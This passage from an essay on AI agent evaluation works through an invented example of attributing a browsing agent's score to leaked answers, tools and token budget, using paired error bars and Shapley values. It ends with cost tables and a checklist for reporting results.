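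At $119 an hour, $100,000 would pay for about 840 hours of expert work, or 21 working weeks. The reviewers may well have spent longer than that on HAWK as a whole, but perhaps very little time on the approach that worked. Their failure to find the attack is therefore strong evidence that it was hard to notice, but it doesn't measure how the agent and the reviewers compare at equal cost.

The researcher may also have saved the model a great deal of searching by choosing a weak target or recognising a promising idea. The full conversation would show what the researcher suggested, and repeating the work with an older model would show how much the newer one added. Anthropic would also need to publish any failed attacks on HAWK and other schemes, because 19 failures at the same price would bring the total cost of the discovery to $2 million.

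The recent records for elliptic curves depend more clearly on a known technique. A curve's rank measures how rich its set of rational solutions is. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026), AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

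Checking works very well here because a computer can confirm that a curve has 32 independent solutions, however the searchers found it. But checking also makes a huge search practical, since a program can test one candidate after another and keep only the best. We can't tell from the record alone whether it came from a clever choice of where to look or from a large amount of computing.

This case would be the easiest of the three to test. Somebody could run Elkies's technique several times without AI, giving each run as many processor-hours as the AI's search used, and publish the number of curves tested and the best rank from every run. If those searches usually stop at rank 29 or 30, the AI probably improved the search. If they also reach 32, the extra computing is enough to explain the record.

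## Combining the tests into one attribution

Suppose an agent answers 124 of 200 hard browsing questions correctly, and an evaluator has to work out how much of that 62% came from leaked answers, from what the model already knew, and from its tools and budget. This example is invented, but the same calculations work with real results.

The evaluator first writes down the claim that this agent can answer obscure questions using the web, with one submitted answer and up to 2 million tokens per question. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends defining what a test should measure before choosing or running it. The guidance excludes agent evaluations because they raise extra problems, such as harness design, but most of its advice applies to them too.

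### From the raw score to a 40-point gain

The evaluator scans all 200 trajectories and finds that the agent took six of its 124 correct answers from leaked pages. With those pages blocked, the agent gets two of the six right. The corrected score is 120 out of 200, or 60%, so the leaks added 2 percentage points. The evaluator keeps the pages blocked in every later run.

The evaluator next runs the closed-book test, with no tools and a small budget of 200,000 tokens. The agent gets 40 questions right, or 20%. The evaluator then compares the two sets of results question by question.

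| | Right closed-book | Wrong closed-book | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with tools and large budget | 36 | 84 | 120 |
| Wrong with tools and large budget | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The gain is 40 points. To find its margin of error, the evaluator can use the paired method that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for two sets of results on the same questions. Each question scores +1 if only the agent with tools got it right, −1 if only the closed-book run did, and 0 otherwise. These scores average 0.40, and their variance is:

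(84 + 4) / 200 − 0.40² = 0.28

The standard error is √(0.28 / 200), or about 3.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 7 points either way, so the gain is probably between 33 and 47 points. Ignoring the pairing and using only the two totals would have widened the interval to about 9 points either way.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If the set had five questions about each of 40 botanical gardens, an agent that found one garden's history page might get all five right, so the 200 questions would provide less evidence than 200 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage.

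The interval covers variation from two sources: the choice of questions and the differences between runs on the same questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured both across many pairs of models and found that differences between runs usually caused more of the noise in paired comparisons. An evaluator who can't write more questions can still reduce that part by averaging several runs. Wang compared different models, not the same agent with and without tools, so the balance may be different here.

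The individual cells of the table are less reliable than the overall gain. The four questions the agent got right only without tools may reflect chance rather than harm from the tools. If ten questions each had a 50% chance of success in both conditions, an average of 2.5 would land in that cell even though the tools made no difference. Zhang (2026) makes this point about paired counts in general in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate agents' tools. Paired counts show how often two runs disagreed, which isn't the share of questions where the agent's chance of success changed.

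Repeating the runs would help show whether the difference is due to chance. If the agent gets a question right in all five closed-book runs and wrong in all five runs with tools, chance is a poor explanation. An agent with a 50% chance of success in both conditions would produce that result about once in 1,000 times.

### Dividing the gain between tools and budget

The 40 points can't all be attributed to the tools, because the budget also grew tenfold. To separate the two effects, the evaluator needs to test two more conditions, tools with the small budget and no tools with the large one.

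| | Small budget | Large budget | Gain from budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Tools | 35% | 60% | 25 points |
| Gain from tools | 15 points | 35 points | |

If the evaluator adds the tools first, the score rises from 20% to 35%, so the tools get 15 points and the budget gets the other 25. If the evaluator adds the budget first, the budget gets 5 points and the tools get 35. Both calculations are correct and draw on the same four scores.

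They disagree because tools and budget each make the other more useful. Tools alone add 15 points and the larger budget alone adds 5, which would bring the score to 40% if the effects were additive. The agent scores 60%, and the extra 20 points are the interaction. We would expect this from a search agent. Without tools, the model soon runs out of things to try, so more tokens help little. With tools but few tokens, it may find the garden and the head gardener's surname but have to stop before it reaches the composer.

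The usual way to get a single answer is to average over the two orders:

- Tools: (15 + 35) / 2 = 25 points
- Budget: (5 + 25) / 2 = 15 points

These are Shapley values, from a 1953 method for dividing a group's winnings among its members. With more than two factors, the evaluator lists every order in which they could be added, records how much the score rises when each one is added, and averages each factor's rises. With two factors, this always splits the interaction equally, so tools and budget each get 10 of the 20 points on top of what they add alone.

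*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) made a similar attribution, using Shapley values to divide improvements in image classification among better algorithms, more computing and more data. It usually attributed 30% to 55% of the improvement to computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) later did the same for language models.

The shares are also uncertain. Treated as independent, the four sets of results give a 95% interval of about 6 points either way for each share and about 12 for the interaction. Pairing the results by question would usually narrow these intervals. The difference between the two shares always equals the difference between the two middle conditions, here 35% − 25%. The claim that tools contributed more than budget therefore depends on 70 correct answers against 50, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 19 points.

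Tools also use tokens, and Zhang notes that adding one changes both what an agent knows and how much computing it does. In this grid, the pages the agent reads count towards its limit, so the 15 points at the small budget already reflect some lost room for reasoning. Zhang cites work by Hajimiri and colleagues in which the benefit of an add-on for web agents could disappear once the plain agent was allowed 15 steps instead of 10. The plain agent also got shortened descriptions of web pages, so the extra steps may not explain the whole change.

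### Why the average is a convention

The four scores are measurements, but the 25–15 split also depends on the rule for sharing the 20-point interaction. Dividing it in proportion to what each factor adds alone, 15 to 5, would give tools 30 points and budget 10, with the same total of 40.

The case for Shapley values is that only they meet all four of a set of reasonable-sounding requirements. The shares must add up to the whole gain. A factor that never changes the score gets nothing, and two factors that always have the same effect get equal shares. If the evaluator adds the scores from two tests, each factor's share must be the sum of its shares on the two. But Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that dropping any one requirement allows other methods. The proportional split breaks only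 the last requirement, and it's hard to see why an evaluator with a single test should care about that one.

Kumar and colleagues also show that the shares depend on what counts as a separate factor, even when the agent and its scores stay the same. If the evaluator treats the search tool and the page-opening tool as two factors, and neither helps without the other, the Shapley value of the budget falls from 15 points to 11.7, and the two tools get 14.2 each.

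For most decisions, the original four scores are more useful than the average. A company limited to 200,000 tokens per question will gain 15 points by adding tools, and one that can use 2 million will gain 35, so neither will gain the average of 25. The average is useful mainly when someone needs a single figure and there is no natural order in which to add the factors.

Averaging also requires many more runs as the number of factors grows, because each new factor doubles the number of conditions. Three factors require 8 conditions, and eight factors require 256. *AgentSHAP* (2025), which measures how much each of an agent's tools matters, tests a random sample of the combinations instead, reducing 256 to about 130 in its example. But it scores each combination by how similar the agent's response is to the one it gives with every tool, so a tool can be rated as important for helping the agent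 repeat a wrong answer. An evaluator who wants to explain an agent's score should measure correctness instead.

### What the division cannot say

The 25 points for tools are equivalent to 50 questions, but nobody can list which 50. Suppose the agent answers *The Cork Oak* only when it has both tools and the large budget. It needs the search engine to find the head gardener's name and the tokens to follow that name to the quartet, so it would be meaningless to say that the tools produced five-eighths of the answer.

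In his 1974 essay *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin made the same objection to dividing a person's height between genes and environment. He says that if two men build a wall by each laying bricks, we can count the bricks each one laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks doesn't measure what each contributed to the wall.

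The interaction also doesn't give the number of questions that needed both tools and the larger budget, because it subtracts the questions that each could solve alone. Leaving aside the few questions where more help made the agent do worse, tools alone added 30 correct answers and the larger budget alone added 10. If all 10 were among the 30, then 50 questions needed both. If none were, 40 did. The interaction is 20 points in either case.

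The split also changes with the starting point. Suppose the evaluator compares the agent's retriever with a weaker one instead of with no tools. With the weaker retriever, the agent scores 30% on the small budget and 50% on the large one. It still scores 60% with its own retriever and the large budget, but the better retriever now gets 7.5 points and the budget gets 22.5. The budget now looks three times as important as the retriever, although tools looked more important than budget in the first comparison.

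A different model or harness could change the split just as much. A model that could answer half the questions from memory would have less to gain from search, and a harness that returned longer extracts from each page might reduce the need for a large budget. Lewontin called this kind of analysis "local" because its result depends on the range of conditions sampled. The evaluator shouldn't reuse the 25–15 split after the next model update, even if the overall score stays at 60%.

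### A cheap version and a full version

Most evaluators don't have the resources to run every test. A smaller version consists of the main run, a leak scan, a closed-book run, a run at a second budget, and a sample of trajectories read by hand. The table lists the work in order for 200 questions.

| Step | Runs in the cheap version | Runs in the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, large budget | 200 | 1,000 |
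| Leak scan, then reruns with the leaks blocked | 6 | 6 or more |
| No tools, small budget | 200 | 1,000 |
| Tools, small budget | 200 | 1,000 |
| No tools, large budget | None | 1,000 |
| A second model and a second harness | None | 3,000 |
| A simple automated search with the same limits | None | 1,000 |
| Replays with a page swapped | None | 1,800 |
| Total | 606 | About 9,800 |
| Trajectories read by hand | 40 | 150 |

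If a run costs at most $4 with the large budget and $0.40 with the small one, the cheap version costs at most about $1,000 and the full version at most about $32,000. The evaluator scans for leaks right after the first 200 runs so that they can block the leaked pages in all the others.

The cheap version has only three of the four conditions, so it measures the gains in only one order, with tools adding 15 points and the larger budget then adding 25. It can't show that tools add 35 points at the large budget. Any extra money should go first to the missing condition, the large budget without tools. This costs at most another $800, and probably much less, because a model without tools rarely has a use for 2 million tokens.

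Reading trajectories is slow, but it can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. Programs like those in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* can check every run for known problems such as guessing and broken tools, so it makes sense to use both methods. In the smaller version, the evaluator reads 30 correct runs and 10 wrong ones, chosen at random. If none of the 30 shows a lucky guess, up to about 10% of all correct runs could still contain one. Finding none in the full version's 100 correct runs would lower that limit to 3%.

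The full version repeats each condition five times, as McFadyen and colleagues did. Five seems sensible given Miller's calculations. If questions are spread evenly from very easy to very hard, using two runs instead of one reduces the variance of a score by a third, and using four reduces it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. With five runs, the 7-point interval on the gain would shrink to about 5 points if the same proportions applied. Miller advises against reducing variance by making the model's output less random, because that can change the model's behaviour and its score.

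Adding a second model and a second harness gives four model-harness pairs. The first pair has already been run, and running the other three five times on each of 200 questions takes 3,000 runs. Zhang and colleagues warn that one common measure of the interaction between model and harness tends to be too high when few models and harnesses are compared, so the evaluator should publish the four scores and say whether the ranking reversed. Someone who only wants to know how well this agent works can skip these runs and save up to $12,000.

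The page swaps are the only step that comes close to explaining individual answers, and they cover just 30 correct runs, with 20 replays each for the original, neutral and altered pages.

### What to report

For the invented agent, the summary could read:

The agent answered 60% of 200 questions correctly (95% interval: 53% to 67%) with tools, one answer per question and up to 2 million tokens. Leaked pages had raised its original score by 2 points. It answered 20% correctly with no tools and 200,000 tokens. Tools added 15 points at 200,000 tokens and 35 points at 2 million.

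This says more than "tools contributed 25 points", and readers can calculate the average themselves. They also need enough detail to judge the comparison. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) asks anyone who credits part of an agent to state what that part changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a minimum standard for agent evaluations that includes the full harness, repeated trials, costs and saved trajectories. Combining these with the needs of an attribution gives the following list:

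- the claim, and whether it concerns the model, the agent or its users
- the exact model version and its reasoning settings
- the harness version, including its instructions, tools, retries, subagents and answer checkers
- the number of questions, where they came from, when they were written and whether any belong together
- the budget, what counts towards it, how much the agent used and how many runs hit the limit
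- the number of runs per question, the answers allowed in each, any feedback, and which answer counted
- the number of leaks, the blocked pages, and the score before and after blocking
- the score in every condition, with question-by-question results and intervals
- the rule for dividing any interaction
- how many trajectories people read, how they chose them and what they found
- every change to the procedure after the first results came in, and the reason for it

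The last item is easy to leave out, but NAAIMES recommends recording each change and its effect on the results, because if an evaluator keeps adjusting the instructions until the score looks right, the score may reflect the evaluator's persistence.

Published papers often fall well short of this. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gave its highest score among agent benchmarks to AgentBench, an early set of tests in eight environments. AgentBench still got only half marks for describing its harness, and it got none for cost because it reported the number of model calls but not the tokens or money they used.

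A complete report also lets readers catch mistakes in how other people describe the results. The table uses the invented evaluation, except where a row describes a different one.

| Misreading | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| "The agent found 120 answers by searching" | It got 36 of the 120 right without tools |
| "Six leaked answers added 3 points" | Two of the six were still right after blocking, so they added 2 |
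| "Search harmed the agent on four questions" | Each condition ran only once |
| "Search adds 35 points" | The gain is 15 points at the smaller budget |
| "A bigger budget hardly helps" | The 5-point gain comes from runs without tools |
| "Tools produced 50 of the answers" | Nobody can say which 50 |
| "Tools matter more than budget for this kind of agent" | The order reverses when the comparison is with a weaker retriever |
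| "The new model is five points better" | The harness version changed too |
| "The agent is right 82% of the time" | The figure counts a question as solved if any of ten attempts was right |
| "Doubling the limit made no difference" | Hardly any runs reached the old limit |
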